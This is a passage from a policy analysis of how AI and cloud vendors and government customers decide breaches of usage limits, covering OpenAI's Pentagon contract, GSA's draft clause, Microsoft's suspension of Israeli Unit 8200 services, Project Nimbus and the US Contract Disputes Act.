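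Under the same draft's "eyes off" rules, a vendor's staff could review government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each access. A vendor would have had trouble justifying a search for violations of its usage policy under either purpose.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a much revised version on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the rule against refusals. The licence now covers only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, so the parties can again limit use by describing the work narrowly. The restrictions on human access remain.

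One provision became stricter. Contractors must now "ensure" that a model is truthful and free of ideological manipulation, whereas the March draft required only commercial efforts. The government can test this at any time with benchmarks it need not disclose in advance. Pullin and her co-authors advise contractors to keep records of models declining government queries, in case questions about compliance arise later. An agency could no longer object to a refusal simply because the request was lawful, but it might still object that the refusal was biased, based on its own test.

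GSA took comments until 3 August. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for clearer scope and more time. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, notes that GSA may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a "deviation" from its existing acquisition rules, or both. GSA does not appear to have issued a final version.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

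OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs of the contract and two provisions that the parties added on 2 March. OpenAI lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The original contract language is narrower than the red lines because most of its prohibitions apply only where law or policy already imposes them.

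| Contract wording | What has to be established | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | That the use fits the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | The department's lawyers and commanders; the published text does not identify whose protocols count |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons | That law, regulation or "Department policy" requires human control in that case | The department, which also writes the policy |
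| No other high-stakes decisions that need human approval | That the same authorities require the approval | The department |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information | That the monitoring lacked the constraints in the listed laws, orders and directives | The department's lawyers |
| Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" (2 March) | What the officials meant to do | The department, which has the evidence of their intentions |
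| "the Department understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking and purchased data (2 March) | What the department understood, and whether the act was deliberate | The department, though a court could hold it to what it wrote |

Under a lawful-use clause, the department acts on its own reading of the law unless a court intervenes. OpenAI has not published any clause that lets the company impose a different reading. A court could still find that the department misread the law, so this is not quite a self-judging clause, which would make the department's own opinion the test.

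The effect of the sentence on weapons depends heavily on the policy behind it, mainly Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". As The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out, it does not require a human to approve each use of force. The department could argue that a commander exercised enough judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and that no policy required human control after that. If that argument were correct, the contract would not forbid the use either.

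"Unconstrained monitoring" is weak for a similar reason. The contract lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities, and the department's own directives. Each places some constraint on monitoring, so the department can say that any monitoring it does under them is constrained.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, answered critics of this approach by arguing that people who don't trust the government to interpret the law should not expect it to have respected Anthropic's contractual limits either. The Decoder replies that an explicit exclusion leaves less room for interpretation than a reference to existing law. That is true of the wording, and it would help in court. But Mulligan has a point about daily practice, because the department also interpreted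 Anthropic's prohibitions itself, and Anthropic could not observe this.

The clearest limit may be on who can use the system. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said such use would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Checking which organisation has an account is much easier than judging what an analyst intended, but someone must still decide what counts as an intelligence agency. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it made this announcement. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run it and the NSA at the same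 time.

### Does the contract fix today's laws in place?

References to existing law would offer more protection if later changes to that law did not affect the contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models must keep to current standards even if those rules change. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi wrote in early March that almost all the legal opinions he had seen on this point were that OpenAI was mistaken. He acknowledged that there was a case for the wording on Directive 3000.09.

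The published text mostly supports the doubters. Only Directive 3000.09 appears with a date of issue, 25 January 2023. Elsewhere the contract refers to "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives" and "Department policy", which would normally mean whatever rules apply when the system is used. The contract does cite the "Surveillance Act of 1978", but the year only identifies the law. Congress has amended FISA many times since, and OpenAI cannot have wanted the contract to apply the 1978 version. OpenAI released only part of the contract, so an unpublished definition could still support its claim.

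Even the dated reference protects less than it seems to, because it appears in a sentence requiring the department to verify and test AI in autonomous systems before deployment. The prohibition on directing weapons is in the previous sentence and depends on "Department policy", with no date given.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, but no new text seems to be public. If the new version requires human control in fewer cases, the contract will probably forbid less too. Congress could prevent some of this by passing a draft defence bill that, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would write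 "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. The department could not then drop the standard on its own, although its commanders would still be the first to judge what is appropriate.

### The protest search under the March additions

Suppose a military unit uses an OpenAI model for the search of phone-location records. Under the original wording, the unit would have had a strong case that the search was allowed. Anthropic's Amodei had given nearly the same example in a CBS interview, saying of the government's analysis of purchased data, "That actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI."

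The March additions seem to address it directly, because they cover "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought this went beyond current law and was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. Then, in comments thezvi reproduces, he imagined an "evil" general counsel trying to get around it.

This lawyer begins with "surveillance", a technical term in FISA that Carson summarises as using a device to acquire the contents of communications. Because the contract cites FISA, the lawyer argues that the word has the same meaning in the contract, and that analysing data the government lawfully bought is therefore not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid because they have no technical definition. The lawyer argues that both involve watching over time, and that tracking also needs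 a particular target, so a single query about which phones were near a certain street on a certain day would be neither. Finally, the lawyer argues that the text's use of "the Department understands" instead of the stronger "this limitation prohibits" must mean something.

The argument about "surveillance" is the least convincing. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", whereas the contract prohibits "domestic surveillance". The contract also expressly mentions purchased data, and courts are usually reluctant to read a contract in a way that gives some of its words no effect. The lawyer could reply that the mention of purchased data would still cover a unit that buys data to follow a named person for a month.

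The argument about single queries works for only half of the search. Listing the phones near the square that evening is a one-time query with no particular target. But to find where each phone stays overnight, the model has to combine many nights of records for each of four thousand phones, which looks like tracking even if the unit asks only once.

The unit could still say that the tracking of everyone else was not "deliberate", because it was looking for the person who threw the firebomb. Tillipman's worry about by-products of a broader task applies here. But the contract also bars domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit, and that Act generally forbids the military to enforce civilian law. A unit that says it was hunting an arsonist comes close to admitting to police work. It would need another legal authority, such as the authority to protect a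 nearby base, and the department's lawyers would be the first to decide whether that authority applied.

It is also unclear why the department agreed to the additions. A source told The Verge (2026) that in its talks with AI companies the department would not give up collecting and analysing bulk data on Americans. thezvi reports that this was still in dispute when the talks with Anthropic failed. Three days later the department accepted language from OpenAI that appears to forbid much of it. The department may have changed its mind to secure a supplier, or it may read the language roughly as Carson's lawyer does.

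### How the safety stack makes a finding

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards where the contract is weak. The department can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs the safety stack. OpenAI does not provide versions without safety training or put models on "edge" devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. Its security-cleared engineers help the government use the system, and its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

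Running the models in the cloud does less to prevent autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. The Decoder answers that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a server, with no human involved. A weapon that needs a data link is easier to jam. This engineering problem gives the military a reason to avoid such weapons, but it doesn't limit how the military may use the models.

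Cloud deployment is more useful for detecting violations. In March, thezvi saw little difference between OpenAI's arrangement and Anthropic's, because he understood that Claude Gov already had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor them. The Northern District of California's findings in August contradict that understanding. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI can see and stop uses that Anthropic could not.

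In the protest search, the unit's request would reach OpenAI's servers with all or part of the file. A classifier might then estimate how closely the request resembles the examples of domestic surveillance that OpenAI's staff used to build it. If the score exceeded a threshold OpenAI chose, the system would either block the request, showing the user only a refusal, or flag it for a cleared researcher. Within seconds, the vendor would have interpreted the limit, applied it to the facts and imposed a remedy, which amounts to finding a violation.

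The classifier is the fastest decider and the only one that can act before the search produces the four thousand addresses. But it can use only the request and the file, so it may allow the search if the request never mentions the protest, or block a unit that is using the same kind of query to trace its own lost equipment. Nobody hears arguments or gives reasons. A refusal does not establish that the department broke the contract, so the unit can reword the request or try another vendor's model.

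Cleared staff could correct some of these mistakes if OpenAI gives them the time and authority. OpenAI has not published how many cleared staff it has, which requests they can read, or whether they can stop a request. They also depend partly on the customer, because the government grants their clearances and can withdraw them. An employee who discovers a classified violation cannot describe it to the press, or even to an OpenAI executive who lacks a clearance.

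### Can a vendor refuse a lawful request?

If the department may use the system for all lawful purposes, it could argue that OpenAI breaches the contract whenever the safety stack blocks a lawful use. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed something like this. Under a lawful-use clause, they thought, a vendor could not deliberately design its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests unless the contract prohibited those requests in some other way. On that view, the March additions matter more than Carson's hypothetical lawyer would admit, because they give OpenAI a contractual reason to build a classifier to detect domestic surveillance, using its own understanding of the term.

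OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack. Under the clause, the department "may use" the system, which can be read as permission to use whatever OpenAI supplies, without a promise that the system will answer every question. GSA's March draft lends this reading some support because it contains both a lawful-purpose licence and a separate rule against refusals, which would hardly be needed if the licence already had that effect. But the contract language OpenAI published does not include the "full discretion" term, so the answer still depends, as Tillipman argues, on text outsiders haven't seen.

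Altman said publicly that it was not up to OpenAI to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the department thought of them. thezvi could not reconcile the two statements, but they might be compatible if OpenAI planned to object only by having its model decline some requests. The department seemed willing to tolerate such refusals as long as the company did not claim a right to tell the department what to do.

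Trump's June memorandum makes that harder. It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or to materially modify one "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". OpenAI would have less than full discretion whether the need for approval applies to everything in that list or only to modifications. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* applies it to everything. On this reading, OpenAI could keep a safety stack that the department accepted in the contract, but might need permission for a significant update to its classifiers. If approval applies only to modifications, a classifier that blocks requests on OpenAI's servers is a capability that agencies are supposed to eliminate.

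The memorandum does not itself change any contract, but it tells agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is vaguer, and agency officials would decide whether a series of refusals counts as such a pattern. They can also grant waivers of up to a year, which gives an agency that needs a particular model a reason to overlook some refusals.

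### Leaving, and who should hold the boundary

OpenAI said that if the government violated the contract, "As with any contract, we could terminate it", but that it did not expect this to happen. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, finds this answer inadequate. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, by Duffy, argues that the freedom to walk away is OpenAI's only way to enforce the contract, and that Anthropic assumed it had the same freedom until the department designated it a supply chain risk. Duffy wants Congress to set the limits and create stronger outside oversight.

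She acknowledges OpenAI's technical safeguards but perhaps gives them too little weight, since blocking a request enforces the limit without ending the contract. Anthropic's case was also different, because it refused new terms and did not accuse the department of breaking old ones. But her argument about the threat of retaliation applies at least as strongly to a vendor that makes such an accusation. Before terminating the contract, OpenAI would have to conclude that a violation had occurred, probably from classified logs that it could not show the public. If OpenAI were wrong, it would itself be in breach.

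OpenAI can therefore block a single request or end the whole relationship, and the published terms offer little in between. The department did plan a working group of leaders from the AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, which OpenAI called a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on new capabilities, privacy and national security. The group could usefully agree on what "tracking" means before anyone runs a search like the one after the protest. But nothing OpenAI published gives the group power to interpret a contract, see logs or decide that a violation occurred, and its planned members all come from the industry and the department.

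Some people think even a vendor-run classifier gives a company too much power. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a state should control refusal rules, limits on use, model versions, logs and final approval of actions. Wei and Shu worry that a supplier could change its policies or withdraw a model after the military has built its work around it, and that officers may be unable to find out why a system suppressed an answer. They propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. The models would analyse data, while state-owned software would choose which model to use, apply the restrictions, send difficult cases to a human and record everything.

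This is a reasonable way to protect a military from its suppliers. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests of the design. The design also does not solve the problem of violations, because the state would write the restrictions, apply them and keep the records. In the protest search, the unit's request would pass through a filter that reflected the department's own view of surveillance. Wei and Shu do propose that the system log prompts, rules and human interventions, and an outside reviewer could use that log if the state granted access.

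### "Minimal refusal rates"

No public case has yet tested whether OpenAI can refuse a lawful request, or whether the department has broken one of the limits. The closest is a disagreement over what the contract says. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the records from The Intercept's lawsuit include an amendment, P00003, seeking a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

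OpenAI denies agreeing to this language. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft and the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked the government to confirm the text, a Justice Department lawyer said the document was the signed version. A few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the executed contract.

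If OpenAI's account is right, the episode is modest evidence that a vendor can negotiate successfully over refusals. If the clause did take effect, the department could treat frequent refusals as poor performance, which would give OpenAI a commercial reason to set its classifiers' thresholds so high that they rarely blocked anything.

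## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a vendor finds a violation

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of a press report that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls, and its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly accused the US government of breaking a limit, so this is the clearest case so far of a vendor deciding that a government customer had violated its terms and acting on that decision.

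The customer was Unit 8200, whose work resembles that of the American NSA. The main service was Azure, which rents out storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centres. The dispute was more about stored recordings than model output, but the limit was similar to one of Anthropic's two limits. Microsoft also faced the same questions about words, facts and consequences.

### The first review

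In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, according to a later AP story in The New Arab. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The company said it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken its terms.

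Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied. But later reports said Unit 8200's recordings were mostly in Microsoft's own data centres in the Netherlands, so neither gap explains why the review missed them. Perhaps the reviewers were looking mainly for evidence that Microsoft's technology had helped with targeting. They also depended on what employees were willing or able to tell them.

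### Leaked documents, unnamed sources and denials

On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the project began in late 2021, when Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure.

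The documents and the interviews support different parts of the story.

| | Leaked Microsoft documents | Unnamed sources | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the store | 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, and less in Ireland and Israel | Recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls, with a goal of "a million calls an hour" | The military: Microsoft has not worked with it on storing or processing data |
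| Purpose | Little beyond deepening the partnership | Planning airstrikes in Gaza and making arrests in the West Bank | The military: countering terrorism, in accordance with international law |
| Microsoft's knowledge | The unit planned to move up to 70% of its data, some of it top secret | Managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the files were audio | Microsoft: it was unaware of any surveillance of civilians, and the relationship concerned cybersecurity |

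The documents show a very large store of data and a close commercial relationship that Microsoft expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The claim that the store held intercepted calls comes mostly from the interviews. The Guardian calculated that 11,500 terabytes could hold about 200 million hours of audio, but the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. Whether the unit had broken Microsoft's terms depended on what the files contained, and the documents provide the least evidence about that.

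### How Microsoft reached its finding

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which directed a technical consultant. The same day, it announced that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through "broad or mass surveillance" of civilians, so it had decided what the limit meant before it investigated the facts.

The relevant rules were in Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for AI services, which Microsoft says bind the ministry like any other customer. In May, Microsoft had said these rules prohibit uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law forbids. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says they also prohibit uses that "facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations". In its statements on the case, Microsoft neither quotes the clause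 itself nor defines "mass surveillance". The word "facilitate" could matter a good deal, because a ban on facilitating surveillance would cover storage as well, and the unit might have argued that it intercepted the calls with its own equipment and only kept them on Azure. Carson's imaginary general counsel made a similar argument about purchased data.

The investigators used Microsoft's own business records. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on 25 September from Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, lists financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. Smith wrote that nobody had opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. But the business records contained information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

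Such records can show how much a customer stores and where, and an email might reveal what an employee thought the files were. They cannot show that a file is a recorded phone call or that the caller was not a suspect. Smith said cautiously that the evidence "supports elements of" the Guardian's reporting. He did not specify which elements or directly say that the unit had broken the terms. Microsoft was apparently more direct in private. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* repeats the Guardian's report that the company told Israeli officials the unit had "violated the company's terms of service" by storing the surveillance data.

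Covington gathered the facts, and Microsoft decided how to respond. Covington is an outside law firm, but Microsoft chose it and excluded the most direct evidence from its review. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to release its findings. The summary Microsoft published the next month gives no figures for the data and does not explain how the records supported the allegation.

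Microsoft reviewed the suspension with ministry representatives and gave them a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms. It has not said whether they offered any evidence. By Microsoft's account, this review came after it had told the ministry of its decision, so the ministry had the burden of proving an existing finding wrong. Microsoft mentions no outside body that could hear an appeal, although the ministry could presumably have sued for breach of contract.

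Microsoft disabled only "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. It kept supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI tools such as translation, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups thought this inadequate and published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to serious abuses by Israeli government bodies.

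### Why Microsoft acted in September and not in May

Smith gave the Guardian some of the credit, writing that its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A vendor that promises not to read its customers' files has to learn what is in them from the customer or from someone else. The first review had only general allegations to work with. In August Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise", and they included a unit, a country and a type of file that investigators could check against the records.

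The investigators could check these details because Microsoft hosted the data and had bills they could examine. Microsoft could also shut off a subscription without the ministry's cooperation, whereas Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the US military did with Claude. But billing records are useful mainly for detecting very large uses, such as those involving thousands of terabytes. The search of phone-location records after the protest would take one evening, and the charge for it might look like the charge for any other query.

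Staff and investors had also been pressing Microsoft. In July, 60 shareholders with more than $80 million of its stock filed a proposal that it assess whether customers were misusing its technology, according to AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. That is a tiny share of a company worth trillions, though AFSC says no such proposal had ever had so many sponsors. An engineer had interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May, and The New Arab reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests. This pressure probably helps explain why Microsoft investigated, but it explains less about the result, since Microsoft was already under pressure in May, when it found no violation.

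Microsoft still found the violation late. Its engineers were working closely with the unit by early 2022, more than three years before Microsoft suspended the services. The suspension came almost six weeks after Microsoft opened its second review, and because the company had announced that review publicly, the unit had time to move its files.

### The Israeli subsidiary

Events in 2026 suggest that some of the missing information may have been inside Microsoft. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* adds that the inquiry examined whether Israeli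 staff had fully told the company's leaders how the unit was using Azure.

Microsoft did not link Haimovich's departure to the case. In its announcement, quoted by The National (2026), the company said he was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth. The Decoder points out that the June summary does not mention any departures.

If local managers knew that the files were audio and did not tell headquarters, the company's leaders could truthfully say they were unaware of the surveillance. They would still have had reason to ask what the files contained. The leaked documents indicate that an intelligence agency had told Microsoft it planned to move most of its data to Azure, and a team of Microsoft engineers was in daily contact with the agency.

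The reforms in the June summary include a review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances in certain countries. Microsoft doesn't say what went wrong, but an employee with a clearance from a foreign government might know what a customer is storing and be legally unable to tell Microsoft. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face a similar difficulty. Microsoft also created a channel for employees to report suspected misuse, anonymously if they wish. Such a channel might have exposed the recordings sooner if the people who knew about them had objected. Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, and one intelligence source told +972 Magazine that this made the work "much easier".

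### Moving the data, and the Nimbus contract

The recordings seem to have survived the cut-off. The news agency JNS relays the Guardian's report that the unit quickly moved them out of the Netherlands after the August story, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. Intelligence sources described the move to Amazon as a plan, and Microsoft's June summary also says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competitor. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Nobody has publicly confirmed where the files are now.

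Amazon may have been attractive because of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it and Google signed with the Israeli government in 2021. The Wire republished a second joint investigation, from October 2025, which used leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to those documents, the two companies are not allowed to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. If they do, they face heavy financial penalties, and Israel can sue them for breach of contract.

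A Finance Ministry analysis found that Israel may "make use of any service" provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israel is also entitled to put any data on the cloud. A person familiar with the drafting said there could be "no restrictions" on the kind of data.

The companies have not confirmed any of this. Google said its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, but declined to say which Israeli demands it had accepted. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and has no "visibility into their workloads". Israel's Finance Ministry would not disclose the terms, but said both companies had strict obligations to protect the country's vital interests. Google's statement conflicts with a government memo saying the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. Google may be referring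 to different terms, because The Intercept has reported that Google and Israel agreed on "adjusted" policies for Nimbus.

If Amazon now holds the recordings, it could investigate as Microsoft did and conclude that the archive violates its acceptable use policy. But if the leaked terms are accurate, suspending the service would breach Amazon's contract. Those terms would also give Amazon little reason to investigate, since a finding it can't act on would only embarrass it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept control of its safeguards and the right to terminate its Pentagon contract.

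Israeli officials wanted these terms because they foresaw something like the Microsoft case and worried that pressure from employees or shareholders might lead a vendor to stop serving them. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted the terms. Microsoft may now be losing more business. In May 2026, JNS reported that the defence ministry was likely to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. A government that can choose between vendors can therefore take business away from those that enforce their usage restrictions.

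### Should a foreign company judge a state's security work?

Several of the sources who described the archive to +972 Magazine said that it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. If they are right, a foreign company withdrew part of a security system from a country at war, relying on press reports and its own billing records, without listening to any of the recordings. Microsoft answers to its shareholders, and another vendor might do the same for worse reasons, perhaps at the request of a rival government. Lawfare says that companies as well as governments may now use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance, and that this power brings new responsibilities.

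Smith answered that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell and to whom. Microsoft did not order Israel to stop intercepting calls or to delete the recordings, and Israel could apparently move the recordings elsewhere. The ministry had also accepted terms that allowed Microsoft to suspend it, even though Nimbus shows that Israel knew how to negotiate different ones. The democratic argument for letting the customer decide is unusually weak here, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections.

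This is a good defence of Microsoft's right to stop hosting the data. It would be weaker if only one company could provide the service, since cutting off a customer with no alternative comes closer to overruling it. The defence also doesn't address the procedure. Microsoft wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the investigators and heard the customer's response, while keeping the evidence to itself. The press reports and the suspicious storage bills make its conclusion plausible, but neither the Israeli government nor the people whose calls were allegedly recorded can check it.

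A regulator could be more independent. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and The Rights Forum, a Dutch human rights organisation, asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority to investigate Microsoft. The complaint relies on records from a Microsoft whistleblower and concerns Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the records, which the groups say show Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handling the app's monitoring and authentication.

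The Dutch authority would apply EU privacy law, so it would not need to interpret Microsoft's terms. That law also lets regulators demand access to personal data, which Microsoft refused to look at in its own review. A foreign government might resist such a demand. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its annual worldwide turnover for certain violations. But Microsoft would pay the fine, and the Israeli government could respond by moving the data to another provider, as it reportedly did in 2025.

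## Contracting officers, boards and courts: the ordinary US route for contract disputes

Many contracts don't say who decides whether a customer broke a usage limit. When the customer is a US agency, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 usually sets the process. An official of the agency that bought the system decides first. If the vendor objects, a board or a court reconsiders the matter from the beginning, usually much later. The Act is mostly used for disputes over unpaid bills, delays and changes to the work, and no vendor appears to have used it to enforce an AI red line. The 2026 rulings on Anthropic's designation concerned the exclusion of a supplier, which is a separate question from breach.

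### The customer's official decides first

The process starts with a claim. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts, *52.233-1 Disputes* (2014), defines a claim as a written demand for money, for "the adjustment or interpretation of contract terms", or for other relief. A vendor that has lost no money could therefore ask whether "mass domestic surveillance" includes searching phone-location records that the agency bought. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, confirmed that a court can answer such a question while the work is under way. The court may decline if there is no live dispute or if awarding damages later would be enough.

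The vendor sends the claim to the contracting officer, who has the authority to sign and administer the contract for the agency. The U.S. Code's *Contract Disputes* (2017) sets the deadlines. For a claim of up to $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide if the vendor asks for a decision in that time. For a larger claim, the officer has 60 days to either decide or name a date for the decision. A missed deadline counts as a refusal, so the vendor can appeal even if the officer never answers. A question of interpretation has no dollar value, and the officer may only have to answer it within a "reasonable time", though the vendor can ask a board or court to set a date.

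Part 33 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, recently rewritten in the government's *FAR Overhaul*, directs the contracting officer to review the facts and get help from lawyers and other advisers. In the protest search example, those lawyers might be the ones who approved the search. Courts expect contracting officers to use their own judgment, and some surely do, but the officer works for the customer and may know little about an intelligence operation. The officer's decision must give reasons but need not include findings of fact, and it becomes final if the vendor does not challenge it.

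The same officer also decides the government's complaints against the vendor. Suppose OpenAI's classifier blocked a search that the Department of War considered lawful. If the Act covered the contract, the officer could issue a written decision that OpenAI was in breach. According to the Justice Department's archived manual *The Contract Disputes Act*, a contractor that fails to appeal such a decision cannot contest it in later litigation. So whichever side complains, the government interprets the contract first, and it is up to the vendor to bring in another decision-maker.

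### A neutral hearing, months later

The vendor then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears mostly money claims against the government. It cannot do both. Either will hear the claim *de novo*, deciding for itself what happened and what the contract means, whatever the officer concluded.

The Armed Services Board hears appeals from the Department of War and NASA, and the Civilian Board hears those from most other agencies. Members need at least five years' experience in public contract law, and agencies appoint them the same way they appoint administrative law judges. The Armed Services Board sits inside the department whose contracts it judges, and the Secretary chooses its chair. A 2010 law also lets a contracting officer at the Central Intelligence Agency choose which of the two boards hears an appeal. A vendor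 worried about independence might therefore prefer the court. Still, board members have no part in the agency's operations, so they are far more independent than the contracting officer.

They also have better access to facts. A board can order witnesses to testify and parties to produce documents, which could include the log of the protest search. If someone defies a subpoena, though, the board has to ask the Attorney General, whose department defends the government in court, to take the matter to a district court. The Federal Circuit can overturn a board's findings of fact only on narrow grounds, such as a lack of substantial evidence, but it interprets the contract afresh. A district judge who faces a question about what a contract means in another lawsuit can also ask a board for an advisory opinion.

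Boards and courts dismiss many claims without considering their substance. Castellano (2021), in *The End of Days for Litigation Over Contract Disputes Act Jurisdiction*, writes that such dismissals are so common that a new one from the Federal Circuit got little notice in the trade press. The contractor in that case had sued more than a year after receiving the officer's decision. Castellano argues that these formalities discourage innovative companies new to government work, a description that fits most AI developers.

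### The duty to keep working

A government contractor that thinks its customer has broken their agreement usually can't stop work and argue afterwards, as a commercial supplier often can. The standard clause obliges it to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is over and to comply with any decision of the contracting officer. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, applies this to Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google's employees asked the company to cancel the contract. If the standard clause was in the contract, which is not public, stopping would probably have put Google in material breach. It could also have damaged the record of past performance that agencies consult before awarding new work. Google did not cancel, though it later declined to seek follow-on contracts for Maven. It kept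 pursuing other government work and won several defence and intelligence contracts over the next three years.

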